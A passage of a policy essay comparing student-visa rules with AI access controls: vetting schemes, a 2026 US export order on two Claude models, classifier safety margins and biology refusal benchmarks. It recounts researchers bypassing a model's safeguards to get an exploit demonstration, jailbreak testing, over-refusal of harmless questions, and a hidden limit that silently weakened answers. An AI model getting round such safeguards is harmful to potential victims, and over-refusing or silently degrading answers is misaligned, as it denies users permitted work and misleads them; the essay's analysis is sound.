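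OpenAI ties approval to a named organisation, workspace and API project, which makes it roughly similar to the British certificate. But an API project is an administrative container for software keys, and the customer can change the work inside it without asking. Until something looks wrong, OpenAI largely trusts the applicant's stated purpose and their promise to test only systems they own or have permission to test. OpenAI acknowledges in *Request Daybreak Access* that it doesn't expect these measures to prevent all misuse.

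An identity check also stops being reliable once somebody else gets into the account. A stolen login is more useful to a criminal if its owner has passed vetting, so OpenAI now requires individual members to have a hardware security key, a small device they must have with them to sign in. OpenAI first set a deadline of 1 September 2026, then gave existing users until 1 October. The key must hold a credential that can't be copied. A member could still lend the key to a friend, but a remote thief would find it much harder to get in. According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*, members who don't comply keep ChatGPT but drop back to standard access.

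Honest users have trouble with the checks too. OpenAI's support staff cannot override a failed verification or explain why it failed. A technical fault once led OpenAI to remove Blue access from some individuals. The company apologised and told them to reapply, but did not guarantee approval. A user's forum post, *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*, describes losing access this way after more than a month and then failing the new check. The post is one person's unverified account, though OpenAI's help page confirms the fault and the rule against overrides.

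### Biology

OpenAI has a similar arrangement for biology, where a mistake could be worse. Only organisations can apply, and each must show that the work fits its mission and name someone responsible for overseeing the access. *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* limits the customer to the uses in its approved application and requires it to tell OpenAI if anything material in that application changes. This comes closer than Daybreak to approving a particular piece of work, though a foreign student in Britain needs a new certificate when the work changes, while OpenAI's customer only has to give notice.

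OpenAI launched GPT-Rosalind, a more capable biology model, in April for companies in the United States, and since September qualifying organisations anywhere have been able to apply. *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) set three conditions for access: research with a clear public benefit, proper safety oversight, and secure systems that only approved staff can use. A large drug company can meet these conditions fairly easily because it already has compliance staff, but a good scientist at a small institute may not be able to, even if their intentions are just as sound.

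### Ten malicious applicants in ten thousand

All of these checks are meant to find a few dangerous people among a great many harmless ones, so false alarms are very hard to avoid. The numbers below are illustrative, since nobody knows the real ones.

Suppose 10,000 people apply to use a powerful model and 10 of them are malicious. Suppose also that the check catches 90% of the malicious applicants and wrongly flags 2% of the honest ones. It would flag 9 malicious people and about 200 honest ones, and let 1 malicious person through. Only about 4% of the people flagged would be malicious.

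In general, if *p* is the share of applicants who are malicious, *c* the share of those the check catches, and *f* the share of honest applicants it flags, then the chance that a flagged person is malicious is

*pc* / (*pc* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

With *p* = 0.001, catching every malicious applicant would raise the probability that a flagged applicant is malicious only from 4.3% to 4.8%. Reducing false alarms would help far more. For a flagged applicant to be as likely malicious as honest, the check could wrongly flag no more than about 0.09% of honest people, which would be hard for any check of intentions to achieve.

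The same calculation applies to the British scheme. If 1 in 1,000 of its applicants were dangerous, that would be about 35 of 35,000. Officials refuse roughly 1,000, so even if they caught all 35, around 97% of the people they refused would be harmless. The true share of dangerous applicants may well be higher, because everyone who applies works in a sensitive field, but it would have to be about fifteen times higher before half the refusals could be correct.

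On these numbers, a flag is a reason to look again but very weak evidence of guilt. A company that refuses all 209 applicants turns away 22 honest people for each malicious one, and if it shared its list of refusals with other companies, most of the people on it would be honest. Appeals are practical, since one full-time reviewer spending an hour on each could get through all 209 cases in a little over five weeks. The reviewer needs the power to overturn the result, which OpenAI's support staff don't have. Telling applicants exactly what triggered a flag would also teach the malicious ones what to change, but a reviewer can see the reasons without passing all of them on, and can ask the applicant for the specific document that would settle the question.

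A second check can reduce either the number of honest applicants refused or the number of malicious ones admitted, depending on how the company combines it with the first. Suppose the second check is as accurate as the first and its mistakes are unrelated. If the company refuses only people whom both checks flag, it turns away about 4 honest applicants instead of 200, but admits about 2 malicious ones instead of 1. If it refuses anyone whom either check flags, it admits almost no malicious applicants but turns away nearly 400 honest ones. The first rule seems better for a tool that defenders need, and the second might suit a model that could help someone make a pathogen.

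A second check helps most when its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. Two database checks on the same passport will usually fail together, so the second adds little. A second check should draw on something else, such as a call to the employer or the details of the proposed work. A provider can also monitor what users do once admitted, which is the only one of these checks that could catch a malicious applicant who passed all the others.

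Unlike a visa officer, an AI company can grant partial access while it reviews a flagged applicant, providing the standard model straight away and holding back only the riskier tier. A false alarm then does much less harm to an honest user. It can still seriously harm a defender in the middle of an attack, and Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders were already running into high refusal rates on frontier models.

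## Nationality as a condition: the June 2026 order on two Claude models

A visa officer can check an applicant's nationality on a passport, even when the applicant's intentions are unclear. American law has long used nationality to decide who may learn about sensitive technology, and in June 2026 the Commerce Department applied the same test to users of two of Anthropic's Claude models. Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign, so it complied by switching both models off for everyone, including Americans.

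### Deemed exports

Suppose the engineering student graduates and starts work at an American chip company. If a colleague shows them a controlled design, US law treats this as an export to the student's home country, which lawyers call a deemed export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* quotes the regulation. It applies when someone in the United States releases technology or source code to a foreign person, and it treats the release as an export to that person's "most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency". An Iranian who has become a Canadian citizen therefore counts as Canadian. The rule doesn't cover a foreigner who gets a green card, because permanent residents of the United States aren't foreign persons under it. A student in F-1 status is a foreign person throughout their studies.

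According to Just Security, exceptions let companies share certain controlled technology with nationals of partner countries without a licence, but no comparable exception covers citizens of China. Their employers must apply for a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls. Each application covers one person and includes a résumé, which officials check for signs that the technology might end up with somebody else. Until BIS decides, the employer must keep that person away from the controlled work.

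Employers reduce the number of license applications with a technology control plan, a written procedure for who may see which material and under what conditions. In such a plan, BIS looks for management commitment, physical security, information security, staff screening, training and self-evaluation. Most employees never need the controlled material, so a good plan limits licensing to a few roles.

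An AI laboratory needs a slightly different plan from an aerospace company, which can log who opened which file. An unreleased model can produce controlled information that was never in any file, for instance when a researcher tests whether it will help with a chemical weapon. Just Security therefore recommends that laboratories log staff prompts to internal models and the models' outputs. It also recommends vetting people according to the harm they could do. Laboratories would check most employees' immigration status and screen them against government watchlists. They would also review the foreign ties of those who run weapons-related tests, and would most closely scrutinize the few who could move the weights or disable the safeguards.

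Employment law complicates these background checks in California, where most of the laboratories have their headquarters. An employer there that hires an outside investigator must tell the candidate what the inquiry covers, get written consent and offer a copy of the report. A witness told the Senate Judiciary Committee that this can stop companies from checking for foreign influence, because they don't want to give a counterintelligence report to the person it concerns. A presidential memorandum from early June 2026 allows agencies to help AI companies vet staff, so the government could avoid this problem by keeping the sensitive findings and sending the laboratory only a recommendation.

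All of this concerns employees, whom a company interviews, pays, and can watch at work. A few days after the memorandum, the Commerce Department extended the same rule to customers.

### The order and its reversal

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards and was for the general public, while Mythos has fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing.

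At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. It required the company to get a licence before making either model available to any foreign person anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's own foreign staff in the United States. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Reuters, which also saw a copy, reported that the stated reason was a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, Dawn, 2026). The letter didn't specify what those services would use the models for.

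Anthropic had hundreds of millions of users and, as it wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. A provider can usually guess which country a user is in, but the order did not depend on location. Anthropic could not serve an F-1 student in Boston but could serve the American in the next seat, though the two would have looked much the same to it. Collecting passports wouldn't have settled every case, because a green-card holder has a foreign passport but isn't a foreign person. Many people also reach the models through other companies' products, so Anthropic may not know who they are.

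The two sides disagree about what prompted the order. Both accounts start with Amazon researchers who bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Rozenshtein relays the government's version from David Sacks, the former White House AI czar. Sacks described the bypass as enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon" and said that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix it or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused.

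Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes something much smaller, a technique that amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws, and that turned up a few minor ones that were already known. Anthropic later reported that every other model it tried could produce the same exploit demonstration, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot. If those tests are right, a Chinese intelligence service could have got the same help from Kimi.

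Anthropic's tests deserve some caution because the company had a product to restore, but the government has said little about its own tests. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, told a House committee in July that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". When asked who had done the analysis, Kessler named the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to S&P Global (2026). Anthropic says researchers at the centre tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

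There may have been another worry. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports American concern that Mythos had gone to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. That would have been a good reason to scrutinize one partner, but it wouldn't explain why a nurse in Toronto had to lose Fable.

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give Mythos 5 to the more than 100 American companies and agencies listed in an annex. The exemption also covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's own. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, and left the restrictions on Fable in place.

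With the exemption, export law allowed a Chinese citizen working for a listed company to use Mythos, the version with fewer safeguards, but still barred a British citizen in London from using Fable. In effect, the government no longer considered a person's nationality if they worked for an approved employer. The employer's role was like that of a school sponsoring a foreign student, except that the student also has to satisfy a visa officer.

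Lutnick withdrew the controls altogether on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. Anthropic had by then trained a new safety classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding. The company also committed to give the government early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, tell officials promptly about serious bypasses, put staff and computing power into joint research, and work with other companies towards a common voluntary standard.

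None of those commitments concerns the nationality of users. After eighteen days of a rule based entirely on who was foreign, the two sides settled on a better filter and more testing, which apply to Americans and foreigners alike. IAPP's *The Anthropic episode* suggests that the order probably focused on foreign nationals because export control was the only legal tool immediately available. That seems the best explanation, although Lutnick also mentioned commitments on "protocols and standards" without elaborating, and those could cover foreign access.

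### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick's first letter cited two legal grounds. The first is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power. The second is a regulation that lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence because of an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence in certain countries. This kind of notice, called an "is informed" letter, takes effect immediately and without public consultation.

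Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) treats the government's second ground as fairly plausible, since public reports of the models' hacking abilities support the fear about foreign intelligence services. But the regulation concerns named countries such as China and Russia, and the law firm knows of no precedent for using it to require a licence for every foreign person.

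The first ground has a procedural problem. Two Democratic and two Republican members of the House wrote to Lutnick about it on 18 June (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). They asked whether the department had consulted other agencies and given public notice, which they understood the statute to require before it identifies an emerging technology to control. Kessler confirmed in July that there had been no interagency review and said that "is informed" letters don't need one. That may be true, but it doesn't obviously answer the question, which was about the emerging-technology power that the department's letter invoked.

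Both grounds also rest on the assumption that letting somebody use a hosted model is an export. But BIS had told companies in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software in the cloud was not an export if the user received no technology or source code. Those opinions were still on the BIS website when the June letter went out, and much of the cloud industry had relied on them.

Harvard Law Review adds two points against the government. In a 2016 rule, BIS said that potential access to a technology doesn't count as a release, because it reveals nothing. And the deemed-export rule excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can, with much work, reconstruct something like the source code from it. If the possibility of reverse engineering doesn't make sharing object code a controlled release, it's hard to see why the possibility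 of distillation should make access to a model through chat one.

The government's argument is stronger for individual answers than for the model itself. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, which, as Rozenshtein notes, arguably covers some of what a model writes. A detailed answer about building a controlled cyber tool could qualify, and the user clearly receives it. But this argument supports blocking only those answers. To justify a ban on all foreign use, Commerce would need to show that Anthropic's filters were too weak to block them, which is the fact in dispute. Export law also assumes that the exporter knows who the recipient is. Joe Khawam and Tim Schnabel, whom the Cato Institute quotes, describe it as built for "discrete transfers of static information between known parties".

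Congress has considered closing the gap with the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export law to remote use. The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026). It went to the Senate Banking Committee, and its sponsor, Michael Lawler, also offered the text as an amendment to the annual defence bill. A mid-July report, reproduced in the Office of Sen. Banks' *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), listed three chip bills that were likely to go into the Senate's version of the defence bill, and Lawler's wasn't one of them.

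Mayer Brown treats the bill as evidence that BIS lacks this power today, which is a reasonable but not conclusive inference. The Office of Sen. McCormick's *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025) says more cautiously that the 2018 Act "does not explicitly address" remote access, so the government could argue that it does so implicitly. The bill also might not settle the matter for AI models. Its backers mostly have rented chips in mind, and IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* criticises the Senate text for defining cloud infrastructure too narrowly even for that purpose.

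Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, had built its platform on Fable 5. On 23 June it sued in federal court in Washington, arguing that the order exceeded the government's statutory powers and that the model and its answers were "informational materials", which Congress has exempted from some economic sanctions. Legion dropped the case once Anthropic restored access, so no judge ruled on either argument. Diana Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, complained in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* that an agency had shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process".

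The government doesn't really need a ruling, because few developers could withstand having their best model offline while a court decided. S&P Global reported that Kessler spoke in July of the "tools at our disposal" for restricting a model whose developer ignores the voluntary process in the president's June order.

### Sorting by country and by owner

Governments can also sort organisations by where they are based, regardless of individuals' nationality. The Biden administration tried this in January 2025 with the AI Diffusion Rule, which covered exports of advanced AI chips and of the most powerful models' weights. It put countries into three groups. Close allies faced almost no restrictions, arms-embargoed countries such as China and Russia could get neither chips nor weights, and most countries fell in between. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About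 to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), a company in a middle-group country could buy the equivalent of about 1,700 of Nvidia's H100 chips a year without a licence, and each country had a cap of 50,000 over three years, or double that if it signed an agreement with Washington.

The groups caused resentment. Poland, Portugal, Switzerland and Israel were in the middle one, and the rule didn't specify how a country could move up. A buyer could also get round the per-company limit by setting up several shell companies. Carnegie still preferred tiers to the alternatives. Separate deals with every country would require thousands of licensing decisions, and the government doesn't have the staff to make them.

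The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the rule, and BIS rescinded most of it on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that this removed the entry for model weights from the export-control list. The government claimed power in June 2026 over people who only send questions to a model, then five months later deleted the entry for the model file itself, which is much easier to call an export.

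The November rule also introduced a new licence requirement. A company now needs a licence to export advanced chips to any country if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides Chinese companies with computing power above a high threshold. A company counts as Chinese if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, so a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore is covered. The same rule applies to companies from Macau and the other arms-embargoed countries. Operators can't avoid the threshold by dividing the work among linked sites. Data centres that already serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

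According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule is meant to stop Chinese firms from getting round the chip controls by renting computers in third countries. The remote-access problem is much like the one in June, but the legal method is more careful. The licence applies to the shipment of the chip, which is plainly an export, so BIS doesn't have to argue that renting out a computer is an export too. The rule is also public and open to comment from anyone until 19 January 2027, although it took effect before anyone had commented.

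Anthropic also has an ownership test. In September 2025 it changed its terms to exclude companies that are more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in places where Anthropic doesn't offer its services, such as China. The rule applies wherever the excluded company operates.

Nationality and ownership tests can exclude different people. The June order, for example, shut out a Chinese citizen studying in Boston and a German engineer at a German company in Berlin. It didn't apply to an American working for a Chinese company's subsidiary in California, because a subsidiary incorporated in the United States isn't a foreign person. Anthropic's ownership test excludes the subsidiary but not the student or the German engineer. If the goal is to keep a model from Chinese military intelligence, the ownership test seems more suitable.

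An ownership test is also more practical, because a provider can look a company up in public registries once and apply the answer to all its staff. But a determined buyer can evade the test by holding 49% of a company or using a nominee, and the test doesn't cover an intelligence officer with a personal subscription.

### Contacts and conduct

Just Security argues that access should depend on a person's contacts and conduct, and it cites a provision of the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) as a model. ITAR covers weapons and is generally stricter than the rules Lutnick used, but the provision says that nationality alone doesn't bar an employee from receiving technical data. For certain transfers, a company may rely on a clearance from the government of the country where it operates, or screen the employee for "substantive contacts" with countries of concern. These include regular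 travel there, continuing contact with the country's agents or nationals, and business or financial ties.

The main argument for this is that American AI depends on foreigners. Just Security cites an estimate from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States in July 2023 were born or educated abroad. Rozenshtein pointed out at the time that a ban on foreign staff would also have kept some of Anthropic's researchers from working on the flaw that worried the government.

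But the contacts test can still disadvantage people because of their nationality. A researcher from Chengdu who flies home each spring to see their parents travels regularly to China and has continuing contact with Chinese nationals. So does nearly every Chinese immigrant who keeps in touch with family and visits them. If such contact led automatically to refusal, the test would in effect exclude people by nationality. It is fairer than a nationality test only if a reviewer considers each person's circumstances and can clear them, which takes time and some skill.

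A laboratory can do that for its staff, but nobody can do it for hundreds of millions of users. For those users, conduct has to mean what they do with the model, which a provider can see without knowing their nationality. Anthropic was already keeping Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate attempts to bypass the safeguards. But this catches people only after they have started misusing the model, and a careful intelligence service will try to look like an ordinary software company.

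This is why the case for a broad rule deserves more credit than it got in June. Controls on a few countries tend to move the problem elsewhere. Carnegie describes how chip smuggling appeared in Southeast Asia after Washington tightened controls on Central Asia and the Middle East in 2023. Access to a hosted model is far easier to pass along than chips, since it takes only an account in a permitted country and someone willing to share it. An order against Chinese users alone would have done almost nothing to stop a government agency, while a worldwide order at least closes off foreign intermediaries. FDD Action (2026), which campaigns for tighter controls on China, wants Congress to restrict remote use of American computing power by Chinese-affiliated organisations and to make cloud providers verify their customers' identities. Verification matters more, because without it a provider can't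 enforce any rule about who its customers are.

An emergency is a reason to suspend a model for everybody, not just foreigners, since an American criminal can use a bypass as well as a foreign one. Officials who learn on a Friday that a widely available model may have become a weapon can't wait to vet its users one by one. They might reasonably stop everything and then make exceptions, which is roughly what happened over the following two weeks. Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block an unsafe release, provided a statute sets out a fair and transparent process. Congress hasn't yet written that statute, so officials used a law about foreigners.

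The urgency argument would also be stronger if the government had treated similar models alike. Rozenshtein cites reports that the government had no plans to impose export controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities. The administration was already in a public fight with Anthropic over the military's use of its models, which made it easy to suspect that a grudge was behind the order.

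Nationality plays a smaller role in student visas. In Canada it determines which travel document a student needs, but an officer still judges each application. In its most dangerous tier, where it already vets organisations and their staff, a provider could similarly look more closely at applicants with ties to a few countries without refusing them outright. Chinese employees of American laboratories would remain the hardest case, because ITAR has a policy of denying licences for them and a laboratory can't always predict whether a model's answer will contain weapons data. Just Security proposes keeping those employees off tests designed to elicit such data and letting them use the model for everything else.

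## Tying permission to a purpose and a level

Barring an employee from one kind of test limits what they may do with a model without restricting anything else. Student permits mostly work this way. Once Canada or the United States admits a student, most of the rules concern what the student does there, such as how much they study, at what level, and whether they can work.

### Study, and work on the side

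Section 220.1 of Canada's immigration regulations sets the two main conditions of a study permit: students must stay enrolled at the named school and actively pursue their programme. The regulation doesn't define active pursuit, so officers rely on guidance, which the immigration department revised in June 2026.

Under IRCC's *Study permits* guidance, part-time enrolment is enough outside Quebec if the student is making reasonable progress. An officer who doubts this can ask for transcripts or a note from a professor. One change of programme is no problem, but an officer may decide that a student who keeps switching without getting closer to a credential isn't actively pursuing their studies.

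A student who moves to another college or university without applying for a new permit is studying there without authorisation, even if the new school teaches the same subject better. Some permits issued before November 2024 name no school, so IRCC tells officers that they can't find those students in breach for moving unless another condition on the permit forbids it.

Changing programmes within a school is easier, provided the new programme is at the same level. Immigration News Canada's *New IRCC Study Permit Compliance Update For International Students* (2026) compared the old and new guidance and found that the new guidance added the words about level. An engineering undergraduate can therefore switch to chemistry without asking the government, while a diploma student who wants to continue to a bachelor's degree at the same college may need a new permit. This is uncertain because regulation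 220.1 doesn't mention levels. The restriction comes from the guidance and from any level that an officer has written on the permit.

Canada thus controls the level of study more tightly than the subject, which makes sense if the main worry is people who aren't really studying. A government worried about what students learn would care more about the subject, as Britain does when it requires a new security certificate after a change in course content.

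The limits on work serve the same purpose. A full-time student in Canada can work off campus for up to 24 hours a week during term (the limit was 20 until November 2024) and full time during scheduled breaks. IRCC bars students from working during any leave from their studies, even one they didn't choose. If a college goes bankrupt, its students have 150 days to find another programme, change status or leave the country, and they can't work in the meantime.

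After graduation, a student can apply for a separate work permit. Immigration News Canada notes that eligibility and the permit's length depend on the level and type of programme completed, and that the student has 180 days to apply. A graduate with this permit can work for almost any employer in almost any job.

The United States ties work more closely to the degree. An F-1 student's Form I-20 states a level and a field, and the student must take a full course of study. For an undergraduate this normally means at least 12 credit hours a term, and only one online class counts towards the total. A school official can approve a lighter load for a few reasons, such as illness or early trouble with English. Students can work on campus for up to 20 hours a week in term. Off-campus work must be practical training related to the degree, except in cases of severe economic hardship.

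Practical training takes two main forms. An internship that is part of the curriculum needs the school official's authorisation, which specifies the employer and the dates. Optional practical training, which most students do after they graduate, needs the government's approval, and the job must relate directly to the student's major. An engineering graduate therefore could not use it to work in a bakery, though a Canadian post-graduation permit would allow that. Science and engineering graduates who want to extend their optional practical training must also submit a training plan signed by the employer.

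### One model with two sets of safeguards

An AI company can write a purpose into its terms, much as a government writes one on a permit. It can also build part of the restriction into the service, which a government can't easily do in a classroom. Anthropic, for example, bans some uses for everybody and runs classifiers that block dangerous requests. Its *Usage Policy* lets customers in certain fields apply for "adjusted safeguards".

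Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the models in the June export order, show how this creates two levels. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes them as two configurations of one model, with fewer safeguards on Mythos. Anthropic reported at launch that more than 95% of Fable sessions never triggered the new safeguards, and that in those sessions Fable performed about as well as Mythos. On hacking tasks, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers in Fable's place, so Fable scores about the same as Opus.

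Unlike a bachelor's student, who hasn't yet learned what a doctoral student knows, Fable can already do what Mythos does, and safeguards stop the public from using those abilities. A user who gets past the safeguards can therefore reach the higher level without training a model. The advantage of this arrangement is that the provider can set levels separately for each subject without training another model. In June, for example, Anthropic planned to give some biologists a version with the biology and chemistry safeguards removed and the cyber safeguards still in place.

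### How a classifier blocks a request

Suppose a user asks Fable 5 for code that exploits a flaw in a web server. Safety classifiers check both the request and the model's reply. At launch, Fable's new classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, distillation attempts, and work on building frontier models.

To make a biology classifier, Anthropic writes rules describing which content to block and which to allow, then uses them to develop training examples. The classifier then has to apply those distinctions to requests it hasn't seen. If a classifier fires, the app sends the request to an Opus model instead of Fable and tells the user about the switch. Opus has its own cyber safeguards, so it may also refuse to write the exploit. Developers who use Fable through the programming interface don't get the automatic switch by default.

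The classifier has no information about who owns the server, so Anthropic blocks ambiguous requests as well as clearly harmful ones. Anthropic also blocks some requests that it believes are probably harmless. It calls this a "safety margin" and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

A simple model shows why a company might do this deliberately. Suppose the classifier gives each request a danger score *s* and blocks it when *s* is at least some threshold *t*. Lowering *t* catches more harmful requests but also blocks more harmless ones. The change is worth making when

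*aH* > *bC*,

where *a* is the number of extra harmful requests caught, *H* the average damage each would have done, *b* the number of extra harmless requests blocked, and *C* the cost of blocking one of those. If a successful attack does a million times as much damage as a wrongly blocked question, it's worth blocking up to a million harmless questions to prevent it. Sending blocked requests to Opus lowers *C*, because the user usually still gets a decent answer, and so it justifies a wider margin. For a researcher who needs something that only the stronger model can do, though, *C* is still high.

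The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks, which trick a model or its classifiers. A weak jailbreak may unlock only requests inside the margin, which are probably harmless. Anthropic puts the Amazon researchers' bypass in this category. More serious jailbreaks unlock one specific harmful behaviour, and the worst, called universal jailbreaks, unlock a range of them.

Anthropic says outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours in a bug bounty before launch without finding a universal jailbreak. Another outside tester sent Fable single harmful requests about cyberattacks, with and without 30 published jailbreak techniques, and Fable complied with none. These results are encouraging, but a real attacker can keep trying for weeks and adapt to each refusal. The UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a short initial test, and Anthropic thinks it is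 probably impossible to prevent every one.

### What the safety margin costs

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched Fable with a margin wide enough to block almost all biology queries, because the alternative was to delay the model for everyone by weeks or months. A patient asking about a blood test result could be switched to Opus, a weaker model, for that question. In August, Anthropic retrained the classifier on more detailed rules, which reduced biology-related switches by about 85% in its tests. Fable now handles most everyday health and classroom questions, but questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus.

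Anthropic also loosened its cyber rules. Its *Made with Fable 5.1* reports about 60% fewer cyber interventions per session for users of its coding tool. Part of the drop comes from allowing the public model to look for software flaws, though not to write exploits for them. Penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission to test its defenses) still goes to Opus, as does scanning compiled programs for flaws.

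Neither percentage shows how many harmful requests the new classifiers miss. A company could cut interventions by 60% just by blocking less. Anthropic tested the new safeguards against attack and found that the biology classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research. Miss rates for the old and new classifiers would be more informative, though publishing them might help attackers slightly.

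Biology has better public evidence on this trade-off. In *BioTIER*, Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) asked 52 models from ten developers 398 risky questions and 144 harmless ones, ten times each. The risky set included dual-use questions that a verified scientist might reasonably ask. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 96.4% of the risky questions, more than any other model, but answered only 76.3% of the harmless ones. Its mistakes on harmless questions clustered among those about subjects that sound dangerous.

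However, a stricter model doesn't have to be much less useful. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 45.5% of the risky questions in May and 73.5% in July, yet it answered nearly as many harmless ones as before. A wide margin doesn't help with a danger the developer has overlooked. Marshall and colleagues found one theme, which they don't name for safety reasons, on which most of the 52 models answered every question. That theme accounted for more than 40% of the risky questions that each of the four strictest models answered.

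The same tests showed how quickly permitted uses can change. Between May and July, the share of risky questions refused fell from 67.2% to 52.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and from 80.2% to 68.0% for xAI's Grok 4.20, though the models' names stayed the same. A user may discover a new limit only when a request fails, whereas a student can read the conditions on their permit and knows that they will be the same next month.

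When Anthropic restricted Fable's help with building frontier AI models, such as designing the systems that train them, it didn't at first tell users when the restriction applied. It estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. After complaints, it made the restriction visible, and a spokesperson told Fortune (2026), "We made the wrong tradeoff". A hidden limit is harder for an attacker to probe, but an honest researcher may mistake a deliberately weakened answer for the model's best work. That risk seems a good enough reason to tell users whenever a limit applies, even if the company keeps the details of the classifier secret.

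### Three proposals for setting the levels

Anthropic chose its own levels, and researchers have proposed more general ways to set them. Under the 2025 proposal for differential access to cyber tools, a developer first assesses how dangerous a model's abilities are, then decides who should get them. It rates groups of defenders by how much society depends on them and how securely they could use the tool. The more capable the model, the more mature a defender normally has to be. For example, a developer might give a flaw-finding tool to vetted security researchers and open-source maintainers before releasing it more widely.

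This gives developers a reason to look for defenders to help, as well as attackers to block. But many hospitals are both important and badly defended, so the two ratings conflict. The proposal suggests extra support and technical controls so that developers can reach this group. However, it lets each developer set the cut-offs, so two companies could reasonably put the same model and the same hospital in different categories.

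To place a system in one of their three tiers (learning, exploration and frontier work), Toh and Jain judge it on capability (*C*), autonomy (*A*), the consequences of failure in its field (*D*), and its declared use and demonstrated safety (*S*). The system goes into the highest tier that any of the four indicates:

*T* = max{*T*<sub>C</sub>, *T*<sub>A</sub>, *T*<sub>D</sub>, *T*<sub>S</sub>}.

A developer therefore can't get a powerful model into the open tier by calling it educational. Autonomy counts separately because a model that acts for long periods without supervision can do more damage than an equally capable one that only answers questions. The autonomy scale runs from 0, for a system that only responds to prompts, to 4, for one that can acquire resources or change its own deployment. Levels 3 and 4 push a system towards the top tier.

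The fourth variable, *S*, can't consistently represent both the risk of the declared use, which should raise the tier, and the evidence of safety, which should widen access. Splitting it into two variables would fix the formula. A harder problem is that the tier is assigned to the system, not to the person using it. Toh and Jain would give organisations access to the top tier based partly on "legitimate need", but they offer no test for it. They also take the boundary between the upper two tiers from companies' existing safety frameworks instead of setting a number.

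BioTIER sorts questions by content, which makes it the most precise of the three proposals. Fifteen experts with doctorates wrote its 542 questions, and each had to pass three rounds of review. Marshall and colleagues propose a different rule for each of three sets of questions.

| Content | Questions | Proposed access |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow topics that could lead to catastrophe, such as getting round the screening of DNA orders | 249 | Remove from training data and refuse, except for vetted safety testing |
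| Dual-use research, such as general methods of engineering viruses | 149 | Verified scientists with institutional oversight |
| Ordinary biology, and basic questions about risky subjects | 144 | Everyone |

Under this scheme, a virologist could get help with a dual-use method and still be refused the most dangerous material. A provider could do this with Fable-style classifiers, without running three separate models. But Marshall and colleagues acknowledge that it is still hard to check a scientist's intent, as opposed to their identity, and that people can share credentials. They also tested one question at a time. Someone planning harm could split a project into small questions that each look like ordinary biology, and sorting the questions separately wouldn't catch that.

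### A foreign hospital applies

Suppose the security team at a public hospital in Portugal wants to use Anthropic's models to find flaws in the hospital's own software. It may not need to apply for special access, because Anthropic lets all users of its generally available models look for flaws in their own source code, fix known problems and sort security alerts. The team needs special access if classifiers interrupt more sensitive work, such as analysing malware found on a ward computer or confirming that an attacker could exploit a suspected flaw.

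For that work, the hospital would apply to the Cyber Verification Program. Anthropic recommends the lowest tier, Defense Access, for most operators of critical infrastructure, and aims to decide those applications in two days. Under the October 2026 terms, the hospital's permission would look roughly like this.

| Term | What the hospital gets |
|---|---|
| Scope | Security work on its own code, products and infrastructure |
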